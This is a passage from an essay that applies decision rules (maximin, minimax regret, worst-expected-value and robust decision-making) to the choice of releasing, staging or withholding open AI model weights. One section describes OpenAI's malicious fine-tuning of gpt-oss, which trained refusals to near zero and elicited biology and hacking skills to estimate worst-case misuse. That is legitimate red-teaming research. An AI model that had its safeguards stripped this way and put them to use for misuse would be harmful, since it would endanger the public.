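The baseline option always scores 0, and another option can beat it only by being better in every state. A company that normally keeps its models private and a company that normally publishes them could apply maximin to the same facts and each conclude that it should continue.

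The change of baseline doesn't affect expected value or regret, because both depend on the differences between options within each state. Whatever the baseline, Release scores 30 points higher than Stage in the Harmless state and 855 points lower in the Dangerous state.

A defender of maximin can fairly reply that the rule is meant for whole outcomes, not changes from a baseline. But the developer then has to estimate how good or bad the whole world would be in each state, including everything the release doesn't affect. Studies of marginal risk don't provide that information.

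### Assuming the worst about attackers

A developer can assume that attackers are skilled and determined without using maximin to make its decision. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to train gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible, a method called malicious fine-tuning.

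They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find errors that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

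The team compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The maliciously trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

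The cybersecurity training made little difference. The trained model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the trained model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. They note that a patient attacker working offline might manage that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

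A developer learns much more from these tests than from counting how often the published model refuses, but the tests don't establish a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the method, points out that the threat model excluded better-resourced groups. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for its own work and then publish the result. The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias, because OpenAI didn't give them the same malicious training and so underestimated what they could do.

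Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance model capabilities. Under maximin, with payoffs measured against withholding, even a small addition that caused harm in one state would have ruled out the release. OpenAI published the weights, partly because of these results. Its reasoning was closer to expected value, in which such evidence can change the decision by changing p. If tests lowered a developer's estimate of p from 5% to 1%, the best choice by expected value in the running example would change from Stage to Release. Withhold would still be the maximin choice unless the tests ruled out the Dangerous state.

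Outsiders can't fully check how OpenAI got from the test results to its decision. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. In one of those six, METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. METR reviewed the test methods rather than the merits of publishing the weights, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication.

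Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for comparing gpt-oss with a baseline that changes over time. Wallace and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Pessimism about attackers can also mislead if the analyst is equally pessimistic about everything else. Suppose the risk is the product of four independent factors, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and the analyst sets each at a level it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The chance that all four exceed those levels is one in 160,000. In its tests, OpenAI made a pessimistic assumption about one factor, how much capability an attacker could get out of the model, and left the others to separate judgement.

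## Minimax regret: limiting the worst mistake

An option's regret in a given state is how much worse it does than the best choice the developer could have made knowing that state. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in a review of Abraham Wald's book, because he thought looking only at the worst states was too pessimistic. Like maximin, the rule doesn't use p, but unlike maximin, it counts what the developer loses by being too cautious.

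### The regret table

The developer first finds the best payoff in each state, which is 100 in Harmless and 0 in Dangerous. An option's regret in a state is the best payoff there minus the option's own payoff. The developer then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if Harmless | Regret if Dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Stage | 30 | 45 | 45 |
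| Withhold | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Stage wins with a largest regret of 45. In symbols, if w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in state s, the rule picks the c that minimises

max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

where d runs through all the options.

Maximin does not penalize withholding a harmless model, because the payoff is 0 and nothing worse can happen. Under minimax regret, withholding it carries a regret of 100 points, the benefit people would have had from the weights, so the choice depends on the size of that benefit. If a year's wait always loses 30% of the benefit, minimax regret selects Withhold when the benefit is below 45 points, Stage when it is between 45 and 3,000, and Release when it is above that, whereas maximin selects Withhold in every case.

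Minimax regret also disregards disasters that the developer can't affect. Suppose the analyst adds a state in which AI systems take control from humans whatever the developer does, and the payoffs are −10,000 for Release, −10,001 for Stage and −10,002 for Withhold. Maximin now picks Release because of a one-point difference. The regrets in the new state are only 0, 1 and 2, so minimax regret still picks Stage. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason why planners prefer minimax regret to maximin. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret did slightly better, with an average cost of 0.329 compared with 0.343 for maximin.

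Minimax regret requires numerical values for the outcomes because regret is calculated by subtraction, whereas maximin needs only a ranking. The rule also does not depend on p, so it selects Stage even if the chance of serious misuse is one in a billion. This matters less when p is between 0.1% and 10%, because Stage's expected value is then at most about 29 points below the best option's, while Withhold's can be 99 points below.

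### The case for the rule

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe an option's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the optimum across all the states. Despite its name, the measure doesn't depend on how anyone will feel. They find it appealing as the basis of a rule for people who don't know which state they are in. *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a 2026 review of methods for choosing policies from data, treats worst-case regret more concretely, as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for choosing the wrong policy.

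Minimax regret also makes better use of evidence than maximin in some important problems. When a health service chooses a treatment after a randomised trial, the maximin choice does not depend on the trial data, according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). Under minimax regret, the results can affect the choice.

Dominitz and Manski's paper is mainly about whether AI could outperform humans at handling missing data. Some of those data are missing because nobody can observe the result of a choice nobody made. A trial can't show how a patient who took one drug would have fared on the other. Likewise, a developer that publishes its weights will never see what would have happened under hosted access. A larger sample doesn't solve this, so researchers need a different kind of data or credible assumptions.

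The two economists doubt that the current approach to machine learning will produce better assumptions than people do. They base this on published research rather than on tests of current models. That research mostly fills gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They also accept that a different kind of AI might one day find a clear best rule for decisions under uncertainty. They give no advice on whether to release or regulate AI models.

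They also do not claim that everyone should use minimax regret. In their view, decision theory does not make any of the three rules (expected value, maximin or minimax regret) more reasonable than the others. A developer can cite their paper to show that minimax regret is a reasonable rule, but not that using expected value is a mistake.

### An option nobody picks

Suppose the developer adds a fourth option, withholding the weights and funding a crash programme of defences against biological attack. If the world is Harmless, the programme wastes 150 points. If it is Dangerous, the programme gains 200, because the defences also stop attacks that people would have made by other means. The best payoff in the Dangerous state is now 200 instead of 0, so every other option's regret there rises by 200.

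| Option | Regret if Harmless | Regret if Dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Stage | 30 | 245 | 245 |
| Withhold | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Withhold and fund defences | 250 | 0 | 250 |

The choice moves from Stage to Withhold, even though the developer doesn't pick the defence programme and the payoffs of Stage and Withhold haven't changed. Withhold would lose a two-way comparison with either Stage or the defence programme.

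The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition under which an option that nobody chooses should not affect the choice among the rest. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, calls the effect a "dubious property" and notes that neither maximin nor expected value has it. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, considers the violation a convincing reason to reject minimax regret when the probabilities are unknown.

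It also gives people a way to manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that if one option is strictly the best in some state, somebody can make it win by adding another option with suitable payoffs. A supporter of immediate release could add "publish the weights and give everyone free computing power", with a payoff of +1,000 in the Harmless state and −2,000 in the Dangerous state. The largest regrets would then be 900 for Release, 930 for Stage, 1,000 for Withhold and 2,000 for the new option, so Release would win.

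One reply from defenders of the rule is that most silly additions have no effect. An added option can change the order of the others only if it is the best option in at least one state. Otherwise, it leaves their regrets unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this protects minimax regret from the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior product makes a similar but better one look more attractive. The economist Jörg Stoye used this weaker form of independence as one of eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's work to extend the rule to decisions made after seeing data.

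Another reply is that breaking an axiom matters only if it leads to worse results. *Econometrics For Decision Making* takes this view, following an argument by the economist Amartya Sen. It notes that the violation does not lead the rule to choose a dominated option, meaning one for which another option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

That is true of the example, where no single option is at least as good as Withhold in both states. But Withhold doesn't have the highest expected value for any p. Stage has a positive expected value when p is below 60.9%, and the defence programme does when p is above 42.9%, so at least one of them always beats Withhold's 0. A lottery with a 75% chance of staging and a 25% chance of funding defences would beat Withhold in both states, with an expected payoff of 15 in the Harmless state and about 16 in the Dangerous state. Anderson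 and Zachary give a similar example, in which no probabilities would justify the minimax regret choice.

They also suggest fixing this by measuring each option against the median payoff in each state instead of the best. With the defence programme on the list, the largest regret is then 22.5 for Stage and 35 for Withhold, so Stage wins as it did before. The median is less sensitive to one extreme option, but it still depends on the number of options. If the analyst listed two nearly identical versions of the defence programme, the choice would change to Withhold again.

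Making minimax regret ignore irrelevant options would remove its main attraction, which is that it needs no probabilities. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets that ignores irrelevant alternatives must be equivalent to expected value with some set of probabilities. A developer that wants to avoid choosing p therefore has to accept that the list of options can affect its decision. It can at least limit the list to options it could carry out and might actually choose, and check whether removing any of them changes the result. The defence programme would probably qualify for the list if the developer had the money.

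### Chances inside a state

The choice of states can also reverse the verdict, as it did when the first section split Dangerous according to whether testing finds the danger. With that split, the regrets are:

| Option | Harmless | Dangerous, found in testing | Dangerous, missed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Stage | 30 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Withhold | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

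Stage's largest regret rises from 45 to 900, and the rule now selects Withhold. The tests are as good as before, but their low failure rate is no longer part of the calculation.

The Laplace rule, which gives every state the same probability and then maximises expected value, also has this problem, as Gustafsson discusses in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. In the running example, it picks Stage when there are two states and Withhold when there are three.

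A defender can answer that the analyst should average over known chances and use separate states only for what is unknown. If the analyst knows that tests miss 5% of dangers, leaving this out of the table wastes information. Dominitz and Manski make a similar point about lists of states in general. They argue that an analyst who lists too few states assumes knowledge nobody has, while one who lists too many ignores credible information, a mistake they call nihilism.

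This is a good answer when the detection rate is known. Nobody knows it for a new model, so the developer has to work out which choice the rule gives at different rates.

### How good the tests have to be

If testing finds a real danger with probability d, Stage's regret in the Dangerous state is 900 × (1 − d). Withhold's largest regret is 100. Stage therefore wins only if

900 × (1 − d) < 100, or d > 88.9%

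At a detection rate of 85%, for example, Stage's largest regret would be 135 and the developer should withhold the weights. Under expected value with p at 5%, the same tests would be good enough to justify Stage, which would be worth about 60 points, compared with 50 for Release and 0 for Withhold. Minimax regret requires better tests because it counts the harm from missed dangers in full, however unlikely a dangerous model is.

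The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the harm were ten times as large, tests would have to find 98.9% of dangers. Above a detection rate of 96.7%, better tests don't reduce Stage's largest regret, because that regret is then the 30 points lost by delay.

Under this rule, a developer must withhold the weights unless it can rule out a detection rate below 88.9%. Any developer would find it hard to show that its tests are that good, given David Krueger's warning that current tests can't establish safety.

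Defenders can reply that a decision to test first should depend on the quality of the tests. The detection rate is also easier to study than p. Researchers could train dangerous skills into some models and count how many of these evaluators find without being told which they are. If the evaluators found all 26 of 26 such models, a one-sided 95% confidence interval would exclude any detection rate below 88.9%. No experiment of that size could settle how many people will attempt an attack. But dangers that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so a perfect score would be weaker evidence than it seems.

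### Dividing the decision

The rule often does better by mixing options. If the developer could put 87% of a decision into Stage and 13% into Withhold, the regrets would be:

- Harmless: 0.87 × 30 + 0.13 × 100 ≈ 39
- Dangerous: 0.87 × 45 + 0.13 × 0 ≈ 39

The largest regret falls from 45 to about 39. A health service can do this by giving some patients one treatment and some the other, so it can't be wrong about everybody. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives such mixed choices for cases where the data don't show which of two treatments is better.

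Publishing 87% of a model's weights has no useful effect. A developer could instead draw lots, with an 87% chance of staging the release, but the figure of 39 is then only an average over the draw. After the draw, the developer faces a possible regret of 45 if it has staged the release, or 100 if it has withheld the weights. The developer would also find it hard to tell the public that it had used a lottery to decide whether to risk an epidemic.

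For decisions that can't be mixed, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* gives a simple test for two options: act if the largest possible gain from acting exceeds the largest possible loss. Compared with withholding, staging could gain up to 70 points or lose up to 45, so the developer should stage. The worst-case regret is larger than it would be if the developer could mix the two options.

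A company with many models could try to divide its decisions among them, but it can't simply add up the regrets for each model if releasing one affects the outcome of withholding another. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the standard treatment problem with the condition that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. Models don't meet this condition, because an attacker needs only one of them. Suppose the company has ten models like the one in the example, and either all are harmless or all are dangerous. With simple addition, minimax regret favors staging nine and withholding one, which reduces the largest regret from 450 to 405. This reduction is misleading because keeping the tenth model private does little to prevent an attack if the other nine are already public.

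### Extreme scenarios in infrastructure planning

Researchers have proposed minimax regret for decisions about flood defences and waste management, and *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* uses it to compare climate policies across 100 modelled states. One well-documented practical use is in planning Britain's electricity system. Each year the system operator recommends how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. Too little capacity increases the risk of power cuts, and too much wastes money.

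The 2015 recommendation, for the winter of 2019–20, was based on five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a colder winter or less renewable generation. The operator assumed that each megawatt-hour of unmet demand would cost £17,000 and each megawatt of new capacity £49,000. When Anderson and Zachary repeated the analysis, they found that two of the 14 variations, the most extreme scenarios in the set, alone determined the recommended 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 scenarios could change without affecting it, provided none became more extreme than those two.

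Zachary proved that when planners choose one quantity on a continuous scale, and the cost curves are convex (roughly, U-shaped), two scenarios always determine the minimax regret choice. With n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine it. This limit does not apply to yes-or-no decisions. Anderson and Zachary describe a case with three possible projects and five scenarios in which leaving out any one scenario changes the choice.

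They conclude that planners who avoid choosing probabilities largely swap that problem for one of choosing the extreme scenarios. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts expressed concern about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were. However, the operator had carried out a thorough sensitivity analysis in 2017, and that year's recommendation held up.

The release example is just as sensitive. If the analyst lists a pandemic as a separate state with a loss of 9,000, instead of averaging it into the 900, Stage's regret in that state is 450, and Withhold wins. Withhold wins with any added state whose loss is above 2,000, because Stage's regret, 5% of the loss, then exceeds the 100 points that withholding can give up. Adding an extreme state in which withholding is the worst option can help Release. If the analyst adds the Hostile power state from the maximin section to the original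 two, the largest regrets are 900 for Release, 950 for Stage and 1,000 for Withhold, so Release wins.

Limiting the list to realistic states helps only if people agree on what is realistic. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a US election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. His true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%, and narrowing that range requires assumptions about the people who didn't respond. Similarly, an analyst who leaves a pandemic or a hostile power off the list has made a judgement about probability without stating a number.

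Anderson and Zachary recommend making some of that judgement explicit. Planners could specify that each extreme scenario is less likely than the main scenario it came from, without giving either an exact probability. The extreme scenarios would still count, but they could no longer determine the result on their own.

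## Rules that use a range of probabilities

The evidence on misuse excludes some values of p but doesn't settle on one. Expected value requires a single number from the remaining range, while maximin and minimax regret don't use p at all. Several intermediate rules use the whole range, which in the running example is 0.1% to 10%, based on published estimates of yearly risk.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, described a choice that has troubled expected value theorists ever since. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out four bets on one draw, all with the same prize:

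| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The pattern also violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets III and IV are I and II with a win on yellow added to each, and adding the same win to both bets shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Experimenters have found the pattern many times, though some recent experiments suggest it is rarer than people thought.

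In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that these choices are a mistake. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have fixed them, so people sensibly avoid such bets, but they wrongly apply the same habit to an honest urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that caution is rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds. Attackers can partly do this by choosing among published models, and the company that supplies the risk estimate may also profit from the release.

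### The worst expected value

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that makes Ellsberg's pattern consistent. It judges each option by the least favourable probability in the range:

score of an option = min over p in the range of (expected value of the option at p)

With a prize of 1, the four bets score 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the rule ranks I above II and IV above III. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom to allow this. Under their version, adding the same fixed payoff to two options can't change the choice between them, but adding the same uncertain payoff, such as a win on yellow, can.

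In the release example, the scores are:

| Option | Expected value at p = 0.1% | Expected value at p = 10% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 99.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage | 69.9 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stage clearly does best, but maximin over outcomes selects Withhold because it uses only the size of the loss, ignoring both the probability that the model is dangerous and the 5% chance that testing misses the danger.

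The lower end of the range does not affect this choice. Release and Stage both get worse as p rises, so the rule scores them at the upper end, 10%, and a range of 9% to 10% would give the same scores. The developer therefore acts like someone who uses expected value and believes that p is 10%. The rule picks Release if the upper end is below 3.4%, Stage if it is between 3.4% and 60.9%, and Withhold if it is higher.

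The lower end of the range matters only for an option that does better when the world is dangerous. The crash programme of biological defences from the previous section loses 150 points in the Harmless state and gains 200 in the Dangerous one, so the rule scores it at p = 0.1%, which gives about −150. The rule therefore compares Stage at one probability with the defence programme at another, which can seem odd, since p can't be both. A defender of the rule would answer that each score is what the developer can expect to get at least, whatever p in the range turns out to be.

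The rule avoids two weaknesses of the rules that ignore p. Adding the defence programme to the list moved the choice from Stage to Withhold under minimax regret, but it doesn't here, because each option's score depends only on that option. Splitting the Dangerous state according to whether testing finds the danger also changes nothing, provided the analyst keeps the 95% and 5%.

But the choice of baseline still affects the result, as it did for maximin. Suppose a company measures every payoff relative to Release. Release then scores 0, while Stage scores about −29 and Withhold −99, both at p = 0.1%, where they fall furthest behind Release, so the rule picks Release.

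### Mixing the best and worst cases

Judging every option by its least favourable probability may seem too gloomy. A more moderate rule gives the worst expected value a weight of α and the best a weight of 1 − α:

- Release: α × 0 + (1 − α) × 99 = 99 − 99α
- Stage: α × 58.5 + (1 − α) × 69.9 ≈ 69.9 − 11.4α
- Withhold: 0

Release is the better choice under this rule if α, the weight on the worst case, is below about 0.33. At α = 1 the rule is the same as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, and at α = 0 it considers only the best case.

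Ellsberg's urn offers a rough check on whether a weight below one third is cautious. Under the same rule, a bet on blue scores (1 − α) × 2/3 and a bet on red scores 1/3, so a person prefers red only if α, the weight on the worst case, is above one half. A developer whose α is low enough to choose Release would therefore prefer blue, the colour with unknown odds, and so is attracted to unknown odds. Someone who shares Ellsberg's preference for red should choose Stage.

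People may have different attitudes to marbles and epidemics. Evidence can't determine α either. In this example, a developer that chooses α to avoid naming p still indirectly chooses a single value of p between 0.1% and 10%. Setting α = 0.33, for instance, corresponds to the familiar 3.4%.

### Keeping every option that might be best

A less demanding test keeps every option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. Philosophers call this E-admissibility. Release is best below 3.4% and Stage above it, so both remain. Withhold is never best between 0.1% and 10%, so the test rejects it.

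Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast three rules for ranges, including this one and Gilboa and Schmeidler's. All three reject an option if another has a higher expected value at every probability in the range, as Stage has against Withhold. That makes the case against permanent withholding unusually solid in this example, since it needs no agreement about p within the range or about how cautious to be. (It does need the 95% detection rate and the other payoffs.)

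The third rule compares options in pairs and keeps any option that no single rival beats at every probability in the range. It can be more permissive. Suppose the range were 30% to 70% and the defence programme were available. Stage would beat Withhold only at the lower probabilities, and the defence programme would beat Withhold only at the higher ones. The rule would therefore keep Withhold, even though it was never the best choice.

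Neither test determines whether to publish now or wait a year. Critics such as the philosopher Jon Williamson regard this as paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason to use a range is to represent the fact that some options can't be compared.

Having no view on which option is better is different from considering them equally good. If the two options were exactly equal, improving one by a single point would settle the choice. Here, Release could gain up to 58 points in both states, or lose up to 29 in both, and the range would still contain values of p that favour each option. A developer that reports a tie therefore overstates what it knows.

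The range can also represent a disagreement between experts that an average would hide. Suppose one expert gives an attacker a 1/3 chance of overcoming each of two obstacles and another gives 2/3, and both think the obstacles are independent. Their estimates for overcoming both are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, or about 28%. Multiplying their average estimates for each obstacle gives 25%. In the averaged opinion, the obstacles are therefore linked, which both experts deny. This is a reason to keep their estimates separate, at least until the decision.

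The developer still has to act, however. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper by Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues, combines the two approaches. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's at every probability in the range, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected value across that same range is at least as high as the alternative's worst. The developer can then tell critics that the evidence favours Stage over Withhold, and that its preference for Stage over Release also depends on its caution. That seems more honest than giving a single verdict or saying nothing. But the weights stay private while the developer hesitates, so a developer that keeps testing while undecided has in practice chosen something very close to Stage.

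### Free information and broken plans

The main objection to these rules concerns decisions made in steps. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone with a single probability for each event never expects to lose by getting free information before a choice. The same reasoning makes option value non-negative. The proof fails when the person has a range of probabilities.

*Can free evidence be bad* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example. Two urns hold ten marbles each, and between them they hold ten black and ten white, divided in an unknown way. A fair coin picks the urn. A bet on a marble drawn from it wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Black has a 50% chance overall, so the bet is worth 1. But once a person is told which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%, because that urn could hold any number of black marbles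 from zero to ten. The worst expected value falls to −1, so someone who judges bets by their worst expected value will refuse it. They know in advance that they will refuse whichever urn is named, so they would pay almost 1 to avoid being told.

A developer could be in the same position. Suppose it knows that, among models like its own, 2% are dangerous, half were trained on one dataset and half on another. The dangerous models might all have been trained on the same dataset, so the rate for each dataset could be anything from 0 to 4%. Before checking which dataset its model used, the developer would choose Release, which is worth 80 points at a 2% risk, over Stage, which is worth 67.7. After checking, it would choose Stage whichever dataset it found, because the risk could be as high as 4%, where Stage is worth 65.4 points and Release 60. A developer that follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's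 rule and foresees this switch would give up as much as 12.3 points to avoid learning which dataset its model used.

Evidence can also make people abandon their own plans. Suppose someone has chosen bet IV, on blue or yellow, over bet III, on red or yellow, and then learns that the marble isn't yellow. Red now has a chance between 1/3 and 1, and blue between 0 and 2/3, so the rule prefers red and the person wants to switch to bet III. Yet both bets would have won on yellow, so ruling it out gives no reason to favor either one. If the person paid a small fee for the right to choose later, they end up with bet III minus the fee, which is worse than taking bet III at the start.

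The person could commit to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this makes them sensitive to money they have already spent. Suppose the prize is $10 and the person can pay in advance to add yellow to the winning colours. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, this is worth up to $3.33. On hearing that the marble isn't yellow, someone who follows their original plan bets on blue if they paid and on red if they didn't, although the payment no longer affects what either bet can win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person should find this embarrassing.

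In defence of these rules, Siniscalchi argues in *Two out of three ain't bad* that results like these reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when people don't know the odds. Bradley and Steele agree that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but they defend the permissive pairwise rule, which they prove never requires it. They compare a person with a range of probabilities to a committee whose members each have their own probability. Every member would like the information if they could decide alone how to use it, but none can be sure that the committee will use it as they would, so the group has no settled view on whether to learn it. This defence will not satisfy everyone, because the rule still permits the payment.

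Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the objection uses the wrong decision tree, because a plan covers the situations a person actually expects. Someone who thinks they might hear that the marble isn't yellow, or might hear nothing, has not made a plan specifically for the first case, so their later choice need not break any plan. Hill shows that, on this understanding of plans, people turn down information only when it has an opportunity cost, because it compromises other information they expected to receive.

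Hill proves that if the developer does know exactly what it will learn, its initial beliefs must have a particular form. For the two datasets, it would have to let each rate vary freely from 0 to 4%, so the overall rate would also range from 0 to 4%. The developer would then choose Stage from the beginning and have no reason to avoid the check. But to be consistent in this way, it would have to give up its knowledge that the overall rate is 2%, which is a serious loss if that figure comes from good data.

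The philosopher Adam Elga makes a related argument about two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone who judges each bet alone by its worst case refuses both and misses a guaranteed $5 from taking both. Chandler and others have pointed out that some rules that use ranges forbid refusing both, and Elga has accepted this. Someone who uses the worst expected value will take the first bet if they know the second is coming, because they can see that they will then want the second.

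None of these problems arises in the running example. No option does better as p rises, so the developer acts at each step like someone who started with p at 10%, and a person with a single probability is consistent over time. If the year of testing finds nothing, the upper end of the range falls from 10% to about 0.55%. Publishing late then has a worst expected value of about 65 points, against 0 for keeping the weights private, so the developer carries out its plan. The objection is still a reason to check more complicated plans in advance, especially those with options that do well only in a dangerous world.

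### Who sets the upper end

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits those choices. They did not specify where this range should come from. The set describes the person, including how cautious they are, so two developers with identical evidence can have different sets.

An analyst can't usefully represent complete ignorance with a range of 0 to 100%. With that range, each option's worst expected value is its worst payoff, so the rule becomes maximin. Imperfect tests can't narrow the range either, because a probability that starts at 100% stays there after any number of clean results. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The analyst therefore has to rule out some probabilities at the start to be able to use test results to rule out others.

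An analyst can always narrow the range by making stronger assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Dominitz and Manski call the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Supporters of release have a motive to narrow the range, and opponents have a motive to widen it. If the range includes every expert's estimate, the most pessimistic expert decides for everyone under the worst-expected-value rule. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

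Some theorists also ask why the edges of a range should be precise if p itself can't be. But to choose between the three options, the developer only has to establish whether the upper end exceeds 3.4%, so an upper end of 9% leads to the same choice as one of 11%.

For biological misuse, history alone can't rule out a yearly rate of deliberate epidemics above 3.4%. Ruling it out at 95% confidence would take about 87 years without such an epidemic, and even that record would come from a world without the new model.

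An analyst could defend an upper end of about 10% by citing Righetti's simulation, whose 90% interval reaches nearly 13% a year with AI help. But the simulation produces a full distribution, so an analyst who trusts it enough to use its 95th percentile could instead use its average in an ordinary expected-value calculation. The best reason not to use the average is that the distribution depends on judgements that other experts reject, but that makes the interval open to dispute too.

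Evidence about substitutes may be more useful. If a release raises the yearly risk by 10 percentage points, p stays below 3.4% only if attackers would find an equivalent model within about four months. Researchers can measure how quickly models catch up on a virology test much more easily than they can count potential terrorists. (A substitute that arrives so soon also reduces the benefit of publishing, so the developer would have to recalculate the 3.4% as well.)

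Records are more helpful for cyberattacks because they happen often. Researchers could compare the number and severity of attacks before and after earlier open releases and use the largest plausible increase as the upper end of the range. They would need to make assumptions about what would have happened without those releases, because hosted models and defensive tools were improving at the same time. Malicious fine-tuning tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss can help set an upper limit on how much one model would help a specified attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months suggests how long a model's advantage over them might last. An analyst using this evidence still has to estimate how many more attacks would succeed and how many of those would cause serious harm. For a new model with much stronger hacking skills, past incidents are weak evidence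 on both points, so a low upper end would be hard to defend.

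## Robust decision-making: testing options across many futures

Calculating expected value requires a figure for p, and rules that use a range require agreement on its upper end. Robust decision-making (RDM) postpones the argument over these numbers. The analyst tests each option across many possible futures, looks for the conditions under which it fails, and tries to design a better option. People who disagree about the chance of serious misuse may still find an option they can all accept.

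Robust decision-making grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who favoured combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful the insight could be if nobody trusted the predictions. Lempert, Popper and Bankes later built the method on the idea that a model too uncertain to predict anything can still show which assumptions a plan depends on.

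### The procedure

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast RDM with analysis that uses models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. An RDM study usually goes through these steps:

1. The people involved agree on the options, the uncertain inputs, the measures of success, and a computer model that connects them.
2. The analyst runs the model for every option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs. Each combination is one "future".
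3. The analyst searches the results for the conditions under which an option fails. Statistical software can reduce thousands of failures to a short description, such as "the tests miss more than one danger in ten, and no rival publishes within a year".
4. The group revises the options to deal with those failures, often by adding warning signs to watch for and responses to have ready.
5. The group compares what each option gives up, then either chooses one or goes back to an earlier step.

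A robust option does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. In the running example, Stage is not the best option in either state.

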